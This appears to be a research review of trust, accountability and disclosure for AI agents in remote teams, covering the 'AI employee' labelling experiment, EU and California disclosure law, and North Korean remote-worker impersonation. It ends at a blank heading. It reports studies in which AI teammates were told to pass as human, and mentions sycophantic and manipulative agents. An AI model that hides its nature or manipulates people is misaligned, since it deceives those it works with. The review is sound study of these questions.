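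Participants also had little to lose. Trust means being willing to be vulnerable, and they were hardly vulnerable to the agent when they could read every word before submitting it. At most, a bad slogan would lose them a small chance of a prize. Similarly, an approver in the finance team who lets the invoice agent draft all 200 invoices a month may still trust it with very little, because they compare each invoice with the purchase order. If the approver stopped checking the purchase orders, the amount of work delegated would stay the same, but the firm would be far more exposed to the agent's mistakes.

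Ju and Aral found something similar on a small scale. They did not tell participants beforehand whether their partner was human, but most of those working with an agent realised it was one. These people delegated more than those who had not realised, but they also edited the text slightly more. They may have been giving the agent more work and checking it more closely. Alternatively, as the paper suggests, people who are comfortable with AI may be both quicker to recognise it and better at using it.

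People can therefore delegate a lot to an agent they don't trust much, and they sometimes delegate little to one they do trust. Someone may have complete confidence in the agent but write the advertisement themselves because they enjoy it. To measure trust and delegation in the same experiment, researchers would need to ask people how much they trust the agent, record what they hand over, and see whether they check work when mistakes could have consequences for them.

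*The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, randomly assigned 791 professionals to work on real product problems alone or in pairs, with or without generative AI. Individuals with AI performed as well as pairs without it, and people using AI reported more positive emotions. Enjoying the work and doing it well might both lead to trust, but the experiment didn't measure trust in the AI or between the human partners.

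### Trust in the assistant or in the team?

People in a remote team that uses an AI assistant have to trust both the software and each other, and researchers have begun to ask which matters more for the work. *Transactive memory systems in superteams* (2024) surveyed members of US virtual teams who used an intelligent assistant inside their collaboration software. A transactive memory system is a team's shared understanding of who knows what, so members can go to the right colleague instead of learning everything themselves. The survey found that trust in the specific assistant strongly predicted whether people applied knowledge in their work.

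Unlike the experiments, this survey covered people who used an assistant in their own virtual teams. But a survey can't show whether trust led them to use what they learned or getting useful answers led them to trust the assistant. It also didn't compare the assistant with a human teammate, so it doesn't show whether they would have trusted a colleague more.

In *Trust in AI-Augmented Virtual Teams*, McWilliams and Randolph (2026) propose a study that would separate trust in the assistant from trust among the people. In their model, both kinds of trust can affect how the team shares and applies knowledge. The paper presents only the study plan, so it doesn't yet report which kind matters more. If trust in the assistant matters more, a firm might do best to show staff where it is accurate. If people hold back because they don't trust one another, a better assistant won't help much.

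Researchers also disagree about which questions to use to measure trust. A survey can cover the assistant's ability, integrity and benevolence, as it would for a person, or whether it is reliable, helpful and has the right functions, as it would for other software. Someone who depends on the invoice agent every day but doesn't think it cares about them could look wary in the first kind of survey and trusting in the second.

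### What explains the different results?

The experiments differ in so many ways that no single cause stands out. The fitness-app teams had to combine specialist knowledge, while the advertising pairs did creative work with GPT-4o, which was good at text and weaker with images. Some researchers asked people how they felt, and others measured what they did. Results also depend on whether participants know they are working with an AI. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a small study of romance scams, people who chatted for a week without knowing which partner was an AI reported more trust in the AI than in the human. Those conversations were very different from teamwork, but the result suggests that people who are wary of AI may be reacting more to the label than to the conversation.

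A larger problem is that many studies of trust in an AI teammate did not use a working AI. In the fitness-app experiments a student played the part, and in the book-tour study the AI existed only on paper. Qin (2025) studied teams of three in virtual reality using the Wizard of Oz method, in which a person plays the AI. In *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance*, a person simulated an AI that behaved either ethically or unethically in three missions, and unethical behaviour affected nearly every measure of trust. In *Working With AI*, Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues gave 217 people written scenarios that described an AI as a tool or as a partner.

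Simulating the AI teammate was a reasonable choice when software could not hold a conversation, and it lets researchers control the teammate's behaviour. Language models have removed the original reason for it. Yet the largest experiment here with a working agent, by Ju and Aral, measured what people delegated to the agent but not whether they trusted it. Most direct comparisons of trust therefore come from studies with simulated teammates, while the strongest evidence on how people behave with real agents comes from experiments that did not measure trust.

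Most of these teams also existed for less than two hours, so their members were still close to the stage of swift trust. Early differences between trust in a human and trust in an AI may shrink or grow as people see more of each teammate's work, including any mistakes.

*A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-Based Recommendations* (Fer, Lafond and colleagues, 2025) tracked 53 people's reported trust over several weeks as they searched for things in images using an AI's recommendations. The AI gave advice but had no role in a team. Interviews can cover longer periods. *When AI Becomes a Teammate* (Mahmud, 2026) summarises research by Hanelt and colleagues on professionals whose fields AI had entered. These professionals first excluded the AI out of fear, then tried it under controlled conditions, and eventually worked with it when they saw an advantage. Mahmud notes that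 this research did not look at teams, and proposes to explore team trust with a computer simulation.

There still seems to be no published study that follows trust in an AI agent for months inside a real remote team. Researchers could ask the finance team how much they trust the invoice agent in its first week and again after its first serious error, while recording how often people open the original documents. They would also need to record when the supplier updates the agent, since a rise in trust after an update could mean either that people had become used to the agent or that it had improved.

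## Does calling an agent an employee weaken the checking of its work?

In an experiment by Wiles and colleagues, calling an AI agent an employee made no significant difference, on average, to how well managers checked its work. But managers whose firms list agents on their organisational charts found fewer mistakes when they believed an "AI employee" had written the documents. Several press accounts reported the second result as if it applied to all managers.

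### The same documents from three authors

The researchers invited the 1,261 managers from their survey to a second session about a week later. Of these, 857 took part, and 813 remained after the researchers excluded those who failed an attention check. The trial's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), dates the experiment to January 2026.

Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Managers in human resources read job descriptions, and those in finance read budgets. Everyone in a field got the same documents, but the researchers randomly varied their stated source. One group read that they had drafted the documents themselves with an AI tool. Another read that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them and appeared on their department's chart. The third read that the author was Alex, a human employee who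 also reported to them.

The main measure of accuracy was a score called F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a manager's flags that mark real errors, and recall is the share of the real errors that the manager flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the documents contain 20 errors, and a manager flags 10 passages, 7 of which are real errors. Precision is 0.70 (7/10), recall is 0.35 (7/20), and F1 is about 0.47. A second manager who flags 10 passages, 6 of them real errors, has an F1 of 0.40. Flagging every line would give perfect recall but a poor F1, because most of the flags would be wrong.

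Managers could also ask for someone else to review the documents. Almost everyone did so when there was no penalty, so the researchers asked again with tickets at stake. Managers who requested a review gained three if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Finally, managers divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the organisation's leaders and the AI system.

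### No average effect, but a large one in some firms

The table shows how the "AI employee" group differed from the "AI tool" group, in percentage points. F1 is multiplied by 100.

| Outcome | All managers | Firms that don't list agents | Firms that list agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | −0.4 | +1.5 | −6.9 |
| Asked for further review, with tickets at stake | +2.6 | −3.1 | +22.1 |
| Accountability given to themselves | −1.7 | +0.5 | −9.3 |
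| Accountability given to the AI | +3.2 | +1.7 | +8.4 |

None of the average effects on the main outcomes is statistically significant. The F1 estimate is precise enough to make an average fall of more than about four points unlikely.

In firms that list agents, F1 fell by about 7 points from 44. That is roughly the gap between the two managers in the example, who differ by one missed error and one false alarm. Requests for further review rose by 22 points from 50%. Managers also assigned about 9 points less accountability to themselves and about 8 points more to the AI.

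The differences between the two kinds of firm are statistically significant for F1 and for requests, but for accountability they are significant only at the looser 10% level. The group is also small, with about 190 managers, or roughly 60 for each story, if its members returned for the second session at the same rate as everyone else.

These figures come from the paper's March 2026 draft, and later revisions seem to have changed them little. HCAMag, citing the 1 July version, reports the same 16% relative fall in error detection. The writer Ragnar Heil, summarising a November revision by Wiles and colleagues, gives 17%.

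### Why would a label change how carefully people check?

Wiles and colleagues argue that managers see a tool's output as their own draft, but when the agent is called an employee, they think they are supervising someone else's work. They may then see any mistakes as the agent's fault, even though a firm can't penalise an AI as it can a person.

The paper calls the result an "accountability wedge", meaning a gap between who seems responsible and who can face consequences. One manager told the researchers that when their AI makes a mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology." Wiles told HCAMag that managers also tend to assume their organisation wouldn't have given them a bad AI employee.

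Some of the results fit this explanation. Managers who read about ALEX-3 were no more confident in signing off the documents, so a belief that the drafts were better probably doesn't by itself explain why they checked less. But the researchers did not vary how accountable managers were, and they asked about accountability only after the review. Feeling less responsible may have made managers careless, or managers who had checked badly may have preferred to blame the AI.

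The rise in requests for further review is also hard to interpret. Wiles described these managers as "kicking it down the road", and the revision that Heil summarises calls the pattern a "hot potato" effect. But managers in firms that list agents caught only 37% of the errors on average even when they believed a tool had made them, so under the ticket rules most of them were right to ask for help. In these firms, the "AI employee" story made managers about 17 points more likely to choose correctly between asking and not asking, given how many errors they had caught. They checked the work less well, but they also passed on more work that needed another check. The experiment ended before anyone did a second review, so it can't show whether the final documents would have been better or worse.

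In firms that list agents, managers who believed Alex was a human employee scored about 5 points higher on F1 than the tool group. They also asked for further review 14 points less often and assigned themselves 6 points more accountability. Wiles and colleagues conclude that managers treat an AI employee as neither a tool nor a person.

However, in firms that don't list agents, managers gave themselves 6 points *less* accountability for the human's work than for the tool's. The paper treats the human employee as a placebo, on the reasoning that having agents on a chart shouldn't change how managers judge a person's work. But the gap between the human and the tool differs by 12 points between the two kinds of firm, which is larger than the equivalent difference for the AI employee. This may be noise, or the managers may differ in some way unrelated to AI employees, and either would make the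 main result less certain.

Other research suggests that people do not automatically shift responsibility to an AI. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with about 1,800 participants. They read about a two-member team that had made a harmful mistake with loans at a bank, such as discriminating against applicants. It was unclear which member had caused the mistake. Participants gave the human 7 to 14 more points of responsibility out of 100 when the other member was an AI than when it was another person, even when they imagined themselves as the human. In one experiment, the belief that an AI has less autonomy statistically explained part of the effect.

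This doesn't directly contradict Wiles and colleagues, because the two papers make different comparisons. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate with a human one, while the main comparison with ALEX-3 was between an AI employee and an AI tool. Nyilasy and colleagues' participants also judged a mistake that had already happened and had nothing to check. A person could feel more responsible when working with an AI teammate than with a human one, but less responsible for an AI employee's draft than for one they had made with an AI tool.

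In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 people supervised a simulated drone through ten critical situations while an AI limited their choices to six, four, two or one. The responsibility they assigned to the AI did not change with the number of choices. The experiment did not vary whether the AI was called an employee, and the label may matter more than how much control the AI has.

### What else could explain the result?

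The three stories differed in more than the label. Managers in the tool group read "You recently started using this generative AI tool", while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. A manager might reasonably check a new tool more closely than an agent that has apparently worked for half a year without being removed. This implied track record could explain part of the drop in checking.

Tenure alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because Alex, the human, had also been on the team for six months, and managers in firms that list agents did not check Alex's work less. But managers who already work with agents may infer more from six months of service when the worker is software, for instance that someone has had time to correct its usual mistakes. To separate the effect of the label from the effect of this history, the researchers would need to describe a tool that the manager had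 also used for six months.

Firms also chose whether to list agents on their charts. The researchers randomly assigned the stories but not the employers, so they can't say that listing an agent causes managers to check less. Firms that list agents tend to be larger, and their leaders are more likely to describe AI as a teammate. Their managers in the sample were also more junior, with 43% at the lowest of three levels, compared with 30% at other firms. Junior managers may be more used to asking someone else to approve their work.

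Wiles and colleagues checked whether daily AI use, working in the technology industry or working at a firm with more than 1,000 employees produced the same pattern, and none did. These three explanations are therefore less likely, but others remain possible, including seniority and the firm's general culture.

Anyone who compares enough subgroups will eventually find a difference by chance. The paper does give a reason to expect this one, since an "AI employee" should seem more real to managers who have seen one on a chart. But the public part of the trial registration does not mention the comparison, and the full analysis plan is not public. Heil says this comparison was not the main subgroup comparison the researchers registered. A second experiment that named this group in advance and recruited several hundred managers from it would be much stronger evidence.

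### How a subgroup became "people"

O'Donnell (2026) wrote in the MIT Technology Review article *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* that "people caught 18% fewer errors" when the work came from an AI employee. O'Donnell did not say that this result applied only to managers in firms that list agents. BCG also left out this limit in its summary of *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues. BCG employs three of the paper's four authors.

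*The New Excuse*, an article by the consultancy Korn Ferry, adds that the same managers were "much more diligent" with humans and readily took responsibility for humans' mistakes. That fits the estimates for firms that list agents. Across all managers, though, F1 was almost identical for the human and the tool, and managers gave themselves slightly less accountability for the human's work than for the tool's.

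The 16% figure can mislead because it is the relative fall in F1, which also counts false alarms. In firms that list agents, the share of errors that managers caught fell from 37% to about 30%, a relative drop of about a fifth.

In the Fortune article *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, Rogelberg (2026) reported that participants assigned an AI employee worried more about losing their jobs and had less trust in how their firm would use AI. The March draft found both patterns in the survey, where managers whose leaders call AI a teammate or employee were more worried and less trusting, but these are correlations. In the experiment, the label had no significant effect on worries about job security.

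The label also did not make managers more willing to adopt AI, one of the benefits leaders hope for. It did make them about 11 points more likely to say they would be comfortable managing an AI employee.

Some accounts were more careful. Krass reported that there was no average effect before describing the subgroup. HCAMag opened with a general claim but later said that the label barely mattered for most managers.

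### One person who answers for each agent

Wiles and colleagues recommend that a person be responsible for each agent. They also want firms to set minimum standards for reviewing high-stakes decisions, and to make sure requests for another review don't replace careful checking.

Firms can follow this advice and still call agents employees. *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents* (Fuller, 2026) recommends treating agents more like employees, with defined roles and regular evaluation, but also calls for explicit accountability and human responsibility for oversight. Kropp told Fortune that firms can name their agents and put them on organization charts if they manage the effects on staff.

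The experiment did not test the remedy, because none of its stories made managers personally answerable for any remaining errors. Wiles and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who expected others to evaluate their judgements examined information more carefully, so there is some reason to think a responsible person would check better.

But the managers who checked ALEX-3's work less carefully had read a story in which it already reported directly to them, and their task was to review and sign off its documents. Listing a manager next to an agent on a chart may therefore change little unless that manager also has time to check the work and faces some consequence for failing to.

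*Creating AI Coworkers* (Cullen and Perez-Truglia, 2026) describes a planned trial of a related idea, registered in July 2026, at a large consulting firm whose employees can train AI agents on their own knowledge. Half of the employees will be credited for the agents they create with recognition and opportunities for promotion. The trial could show whether people put more effort into an agent when it benefits their reputation, but credit for creating an agent is different from blame for its mistakes.

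To test the remedy directly, researchers could give all managers the same agent with the same work history, and tell only half of them that the firm will trace any remaining errors to them by name. The researchers would then need to follow the documents through any second review and count the errors left at the end.

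## Should people be told which of their teammates are AI?

Firms should tell people which of their teammates are AI. People are bad at working this out, and an agent can change how a team behaves even when its teammates don't realize it is AI. The main objection is that people trust work less once they know AI was involved. Researchers have often found this loss of trust when workers admit to using AI, but there is much less evidence of it for agents labeled as AI.

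### Can people tell without a label?

*The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025) studied 905 people in 572 online groups of three. Some groups were entirely human, and others had one or two AI members. Each group spent ten minutes in a text chat on one of three tasks: ranking salvaged items after a crash landing in the cold, deciding whom a self-driving car should protect, or inventing a film plot. Everyone appeared as Kevin, Stuart or Bob, and the researchers did not tell participants that a teammate might be an AI.

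Each AI member had either a supportive persona, which encouraged people and looked for agreement, or a contrarian one, which questioned assumptions and disagreed. Both had instructions to hide that they were AI, and they wrote casually, with occasional small mistakes. The software checked the chat roughly every 25 seconds and posted a message about half the time, which made the timing of its replies seem more human.

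Afterwards, participants marked each teammate as human, AI or "not sure". They recognised 30.8% of their AI teammates as AI and mistook almost the same share of their human teammates (27.6%) for AI.

AI agents are sometimes easier to detect than those Yan and colleagues designed to pass as human in a short chat. In Ju and Aral's advertising experiment, most people recognised the agent. Teammates might also recognise an invoice agent if it answers at three in the morning.

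The personas affected people whether or not they had noticed the AI. One contrarian AI lowered psychological safety by about 0.67 standard deviations compared with all-human groups, and two lowered it by about 0.88. Two raters who did not know which groups contained an AI scored discussion quality about 0.59 standard deviations higher in groups of two people and a supportive AI than in all-human groups, and about 0.86 lower in groups with a contrarian AI. The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for how well each participant had distinguished humans from AI.

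The one benefit of the contrarian AI was that people who had worked with it improved their survival rankings more than members of all-human groups did, although they felt less safe speaking up.

This experiment didn't label AI teammates, so it can't show whether labels would have weakened the effects. It also had no humans playing the contrarian, and a blunt human might have had the same influence as a blunt AI.

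In *What Happens When Humans Believe Their Teammate is an AI?*, Musick, O'Neill and colleagues (2021) led some members of 46 all-human teams to believe that one or more of their teammates were autonomous agents. In interviews after a simulated team task, people described their teammates and their teamwork differently depending on how many agents they thought were on the team. Since no agents were present, the belief itself must have made the difference, perhaps partly by changing how people treated one another. Interviews can't show how large the difference was.

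A label can therefore correct a mistake, but it can also bring in expectations that have nothing to do with the particular agent.

### What workers lose by admitting they used AI

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on how disclosing AI use affects trust. Participants consistently trusted people who disclosed that they had used AI less than people who disclosed nothing. Those disclosing it included supervisors, subordinates, professors and analysts.

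*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes research with more than 5,000 participants in total. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Gentler wording did not prevent the loss of trust, even when people said they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed the result. The loss was smaller, but still present, among participants who liked technology and thought AI accurate.

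Hiding the use of AI is risky too, because trust fell even further when a third party exposed it.

In 2026 the same researchers, Schilke and Reimann, studied why disclosing AI use affects trust. In an experiment for *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, they asked 94 people to imagine working at a warehouse and read a dismissal letter from the managing director to a co-worker. Some saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the others saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.38 in the first group and 2.81 in the second, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations. The first group also found the director's way of working less typical, and the director less committed and less authentic.

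Schilke and Reimann argue that observers first notice something unusual, and then start to doubt the person's effort and sincerity. They measured these impressions but did not vary them separately, so the order is uncertain. Many people would expect a manager to take personal care over a dismissal letter, so admitting to AI help with a stock report might reduce trust less. The participants judged a stranger, as people do when they form swift trust, and a colleague with a long record of good work might lose less trust. The researchers also expect the loss of trust to shrink if using AI comes to seem normal.

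Other recent findings are mixed. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) cites studies of news that found similar penalties, but also an advertising study that found both positive and negative effects. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) varied how much detail news readers received about the use of AI and found that only some disclosures lowered trust.

People may punish AI use as well as distrust it. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), participants gave up some of their own money to punish peers who had used a language model, and they punished heavy use more. They also punished self-reported low use more harshly than low use they could observe. They apparently did not believe the self-reports, which suggests that a record of what the AI did might help an honest worker more than a statement would.

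Workers have understandable reasons to keep quiet about using AI. One respondent in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) said, "I would probably be ashamed to admit using the tools." Others would tell colleagues but not clients. According to *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), freelancers have a further reason because their future work depends on public reviews. A firm that requires staff to disclose AI use but never checks will mostly penalise those who comply.

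### Why an agent's label is different

When an accountant admits that AI wrote the monthly report, colleagues may think the accountant took a shortcut, and wonder about earlier reports. Labelling the invoice agent as AI doesn't reveal a shortcut, because nobody expected software to make an effort. Commitment and authenticity, two of the impressions that Schilke and Reimann measured, hardly apply to it, so the losses of 16% to 20% can't be used to predict how people will react to a labelled agent. A label may still affect what people think of the firm, for instance if a supplier resents having to discuss a late payment with software.

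Experiments that labelled a teammate as AI have found smaller or less consistent effects. In Georganta and Ulfert's fitness-app study, people in pairs were slightly less confident in the competence of a supposed AI teammate, but people in teams of three were not. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) found no detectable difference in how much people contributed to a group when one member was labelled as AI. Its participants saw only anonymous, combined results, so they could not single out the AI for blame or reward. The label might matter more in a finance team, where everyone can see which account misread a credit note.

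There still seems to be no published field study in which a firm labelled its agents in some teams but not others. The ALEX-3 experiment comes closest, but its managers never worked with a live agent.

Labels may also protect human teammates from being mistaken for AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes the "Replicant Effect", in which people trust AI-written material less when they believe they are seeing a mix of AI and non-AI material. People on a remote team with unlabelled agents are in that situation. In Yan's groups, more than a quarter of the judgements about human teammates wrongly identified them as AI. If every agent had a reliable label, colleagues would have less reason to suspect a person who writes stiffly.

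### Is a label enough?

One reason to tell people is consent. A bookkeeper might tell a friendly colleague in accounts payable that they are struggling with the workload, but probably wouldn't if they knew the colleague was software. Consent is limited at work because the bookkeeper usually can't refuse to deal with the agent, but they can still decide what to tell it. Yan and colleagues explained the deception to participants at the end of the study, whereas someone deceived by an unlabelled agent at work may never find out.

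Disclosure should also give people more accurate expectations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that people who know they are dealing with AI can avoid relying on it too much. However, an "AI" label alone may not be enough. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested banners above a chat with a sycophantic AI system, one too ready to agree with the user. A plain AI label made no significant difference to what people thought of the system, perhaps because they already knew it was AI. Explicit warnings about sycophancy lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had little effect on how far people followed the system's advice.

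More specific information seems to work better. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), showing people the manipulative tactics an agent was using significantly reduced its influence on their beliefs. Neither experiment involved routine office work, but an approver would probably learn more from a warning that the agent often misreads credit notes than from a general AI label.

A third reason for disclosure is that people need to know where to complain. A supplier whose invoice has gone unpaid for six weeks may need to reach someone with the authority to fix the problem. Labeling an agent as AI helps only if the label also names that person, who may not be the manager listed above the agent on the organization chart.

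Staff might reject an agent's good work because it is labelled as AI. A firm worried about this would do better to show staff how accurate the agent has been than to give it a human name and say nothing. If people react to a hidden agent as they do to a worker caught using AI, the firm will lose more trust when somebody finds out than it would have lost by labelling the agent.

People may also stop noticing labels. The Commission warns of "banner blindness" and recommends fitting disclosures to the situation. For the invoice agent, this might mean a small permanent mark in ordinary chat and a more prominent notice when it passes on a change of bank details.

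False labels are harder to deal with. Once a team labels its known agents, colleagues will tend to assume that every unlabeled account belongs to a person, which helps anyone secretly running an agent. A firm can reduce this risk by having its staff directory assign the labels, so that users can't add or remove them. Proving that a label is true takes further technical checks, and impostors who pass as human are a separate problem.

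### What the law requires

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers to design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting directly with AI, unless this is obvious. Some law-enforcement systems are exempt.

A 2026 amendment postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, but it did not delay this duty. The law firm Goodwin, in *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), describes one narrow exception, which gave older generative systems extra time to add the machine-readable marks that Article 50(2) requires in AI-generated content. That extra time ended on 2 December 2026, according to *AI Act update* by FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation.

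The provider is usually the company that supplies the agent, but a firm that develops an agent and uses it under its own name becomes the provider. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, which interpret the duty broadly for agents, an agent should disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. It should do this by the first interaction at the latest, and again whenever someone asks about its nature or seems confused about it.

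The duty can apply to messages between colleagues, because it protects people at work as well as consumers. If the invoice agent writes directly to someone in the finance team, the duty applies unless it is obvious that the sender is an AI. One example the Commission gives of an obvious case is an internal assistant for trained staff who know they are using AI. The ten people who helped introduce the agent would probably fall under this exception. A new employee who has heard nothing about it might not, especially if the agent has a human name and photograph. Suppliers would normally need to be told as well.

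Article 50(1) does not cover a message that an accountant drafts with AI, properly reviews and sends as their own, because the recipient is dealing with the accountant. The firm can still require disclosure in its own policy.

As enacted, California's bot law, Senate Bill 1001 of 2018, prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity to deceive them into a commercial transaction or influence their vote. The law applies to public-facing websites and applications, so it does not cover a private team chat and probably does not cover an email to a supplier.

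### Three labels for the invoice agent

Suppose a team calls its invoice agent Sam Reed. An outside company runs the agent, and Maria Chen, a finance manager, is responsible for it.

| Label | What colleagues learn | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Reed | A name that sounds human | That Sam is software, who runs it and who answers for it |
| Sam Reed (AI) | That Sam is software | Who runs it and who answers for it |
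| Sam Reed (AI), run by the outside company, responsible person Maria Chen | What Sam is, who runs it and whom to contact | How accurate it is |

Showing only the agent's name is the worst choice, because people who meet the agent later will probably take it for a person. Calling it "Sam, finance assistant" would not help much, since a human can be an assistant too. The Commission lists vague uses of "assistant" among signals that are insufficient on their own.

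Adding "AI" corrects that mistake and may be enough for a colleague who already knows the agent. It does not help a supplier who wants to dispute a payment, or a new employee who notices the agent sending the same request to 40 customers. Both need to reach a person quickly. The supplier also needs to know which firm the agent represents, so the label on outgoing emails should include the firm's name.

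The third label is the best default for a remote team, though nobody appears to have tested the three against one another. It would be too long to repeat above every chat message, so the team could show "Sam Reed (AI), Maria Chen responsible" beside each message and put the operator's name and the agent's permissions in a clickable profile. The AI mark should stay visible because colleagues may never open the profile. The directory also has to update the label when Maria changes jobs, or complaints will go to someone who can no longer act on them.

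A colleague who sees Maria's name beside a message may also wrongly assume that she has read and approved it, and so check it less carefully. The label should therefore use "responsible" for her ongoing role, and reserve "approved by Maria Chen" for messages and payments that she has reviewed.

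## What has impersonation in remote hiring shown about identity checks?

A new remote colleague can pass every identity check at hiring and still not be the person who does the work. The best-documented examples involve IT workers whom the North Korean government places in remote jobs abroad under other people's names. According to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), the government takes an estimated 85–90% of the money. Although these workers are people, their employers knew them only through accounts, messages and video calls, as they would an AI agent.

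### Three people behind one employee

In 2022 and 2023, a North Korean IT worker in China used a real man's stolen identity to work remotely for several American companies, which thought they employed Andrew M. in Nashville, Tennessee. The companies posted the work laptops to the home of Matthew Knoot, who kept them running and let the worker control them over the internet. In May 2026, a court sentenced Knoot to 18 months in prison. The Justice Department describes the case in *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*.

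Most of the cases involve a borrowed or stolen identity, a helper in the employer's country who receives the laptop, and a different person who does the work. Investigators call a home that hosts these computers a laptop farm. In the Nashville case, the name belonged to a real American and the laptops were at the address on file, so checking either might have revealed nothing wrong.

In some schemes, the person named in the contract, the person in the interview and the person writing the code may all be different. The FBI reports that North Korean workers now pay Americans to appear on camera, attend interviews and take drug tests for them. Once hired, some of these workers pass the work on to freelancers in South Asia or West Africa for a fraction of the salary.

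An employer may still get good work from someone hired under a false identity. *PurpleDelta's Fraudulent Employment Operations*, a report by Recorded Future, a security company that sells information about such threats, describes a recorded meeting in which a manager praised one of these workers for coding ability but complained about absences and poor communication. Colleagues can form accurate, knowledge-based trust in the work while being wrong about who is doing it.

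The worker can read anything the account has access to. In one case, someone overseas opened export-controlled files at a Californian defence contractor. The FBI says these workers almost always take data out of the company, because most have to record their screens to show their own supervisors their day's work.

### What the courts have established, and what remains an estimate

The largest of these cases ended in April 2026, when a court sentenced Kejia Wang to nine years in prison and Zhenxing Wang to seven years and eight months. According to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, they and their partners used the identities of at least 80 Americans. Kejia Wang supervised at least five helpers, who together kept hundreds of company computers in their homes.

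The table compares this case with three others that ended in prison sentences in 2026. The figures come from court documents and the department's announcements.

| Defendants | US companies | Income from the jobs | Companies' other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | More than 100 | More than $5 million | At least $3 million |
| Erick Prince | More than 64 | More than $943,000 | More than $1 million |
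| Oleksandr Didenko | 40 | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | Not stated |
| Matthew Knoot | At least 4 | More than $250,000 | More than $500,000 |

For Knoot and Prince, the cost of auditing and repairing systems afterwards was greater than the salaries. Knoot himself received only $15,100.

Adding up all the numbers in the Justice Department's announcements would count some cases twice and mix guilty pleas with unproven charges. In November 2025, the department announced five guilty pleas involving more than 136 companies and $2.2 million, but that total already includes Prince and Didenko. Otto (2026), in *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme*, reports a newer case, an October 2026 indictment that alleges jobs at more than 70 companies and about $3 million in pay.

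Estimates of the whole programme's income are far larger and much less certain. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* puts it at nearly $800 million in 2024. Other official estimates seem to imply a much lower total. The figures in *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), from the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of eleven governments, add up to roughly 1,450 to 3,200 workers inside and outside North Korea in early 2025. The same report estimates that a worker typically earns $3,500 to $10,000 a month, according to 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025).

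Even 3,200 workers earning $10,000 a month would bring in only about $384 million a year. Reaching $800 million would take an average of $250,000 each. The monitoring team calls its headcount conservative, and some workers earn much more than the typical range, so the $800 million figure is possible, but it is less well established than the $5 million in the Wang case.

### The July 2026 alert

On 31 July 2026, the United States, Japan, South Korea and eight allied governments published a joint warning, the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026). It urges online work platforms to examine identity documents more strictly, require in-person interviews and detect suspicious accounts. It also reminds companies that paying North Korean IT workers may break the law in many countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea.

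The alert lists separate warning signs for platforms and employers. A platform can see that several accounts share one identity document, or that the name on an account differs from the name on the bank account. An employer is better placed to notice that an applicant refuses video calls, asks for payment in cryptocurrency or seems to be a different person at different times of day. The governments advise being suspicious when several of these signs appear together.

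North Korea called the accusations unfounded and accused the United States and its allies of trying to tarnish its image, according to *DPRK blasts US-led cyber threat warning* (2026) from RTHK, Hong Kong's public broadcaster. The court cases are the best response to this denial because they rest on evidence about particular laptops, payments and people.

### Rented accounts on freelance platforms

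Clients on freelance platforms often use profiles and ratings to choose between strangers bidding for short contracts. An account with a good history is therefore valuable to someone who can't get work under their own name.

The Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme* describes a website through which Didenko sold or rented identities to overseas workers, who used them to get hired on two American platforms. He managed as many as 871 of these identities.

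Some account holders let other people use their accounts. Recorded Future found a message asking freelancers to let someone else work through their account and computer for 10% of the earnings. The FBI has seen workers pay to use professional networking accounts with years of legitimate activity.

In such a case, every rating on the profile may be honest. Past clients really did get good work from the account's owner, but the next client will get someone else's. Stricter document checks when people sign up won't stop this, because the owner is a real person with a real passport. The platform would have to notice that the account had changed hands, perhaps from a new bank account or an unfamiliar pattern of logins. (Impostors also post false reviews of themselves, which is a different problem.)

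The monitoring team's report shows that references can fail in a similar way. One worker operated at least 12 invented identities in Europe and the United States and used some of them to recommend others. Some workers recommended their own other identities to a company that had dismissed them.

### What AI has changed

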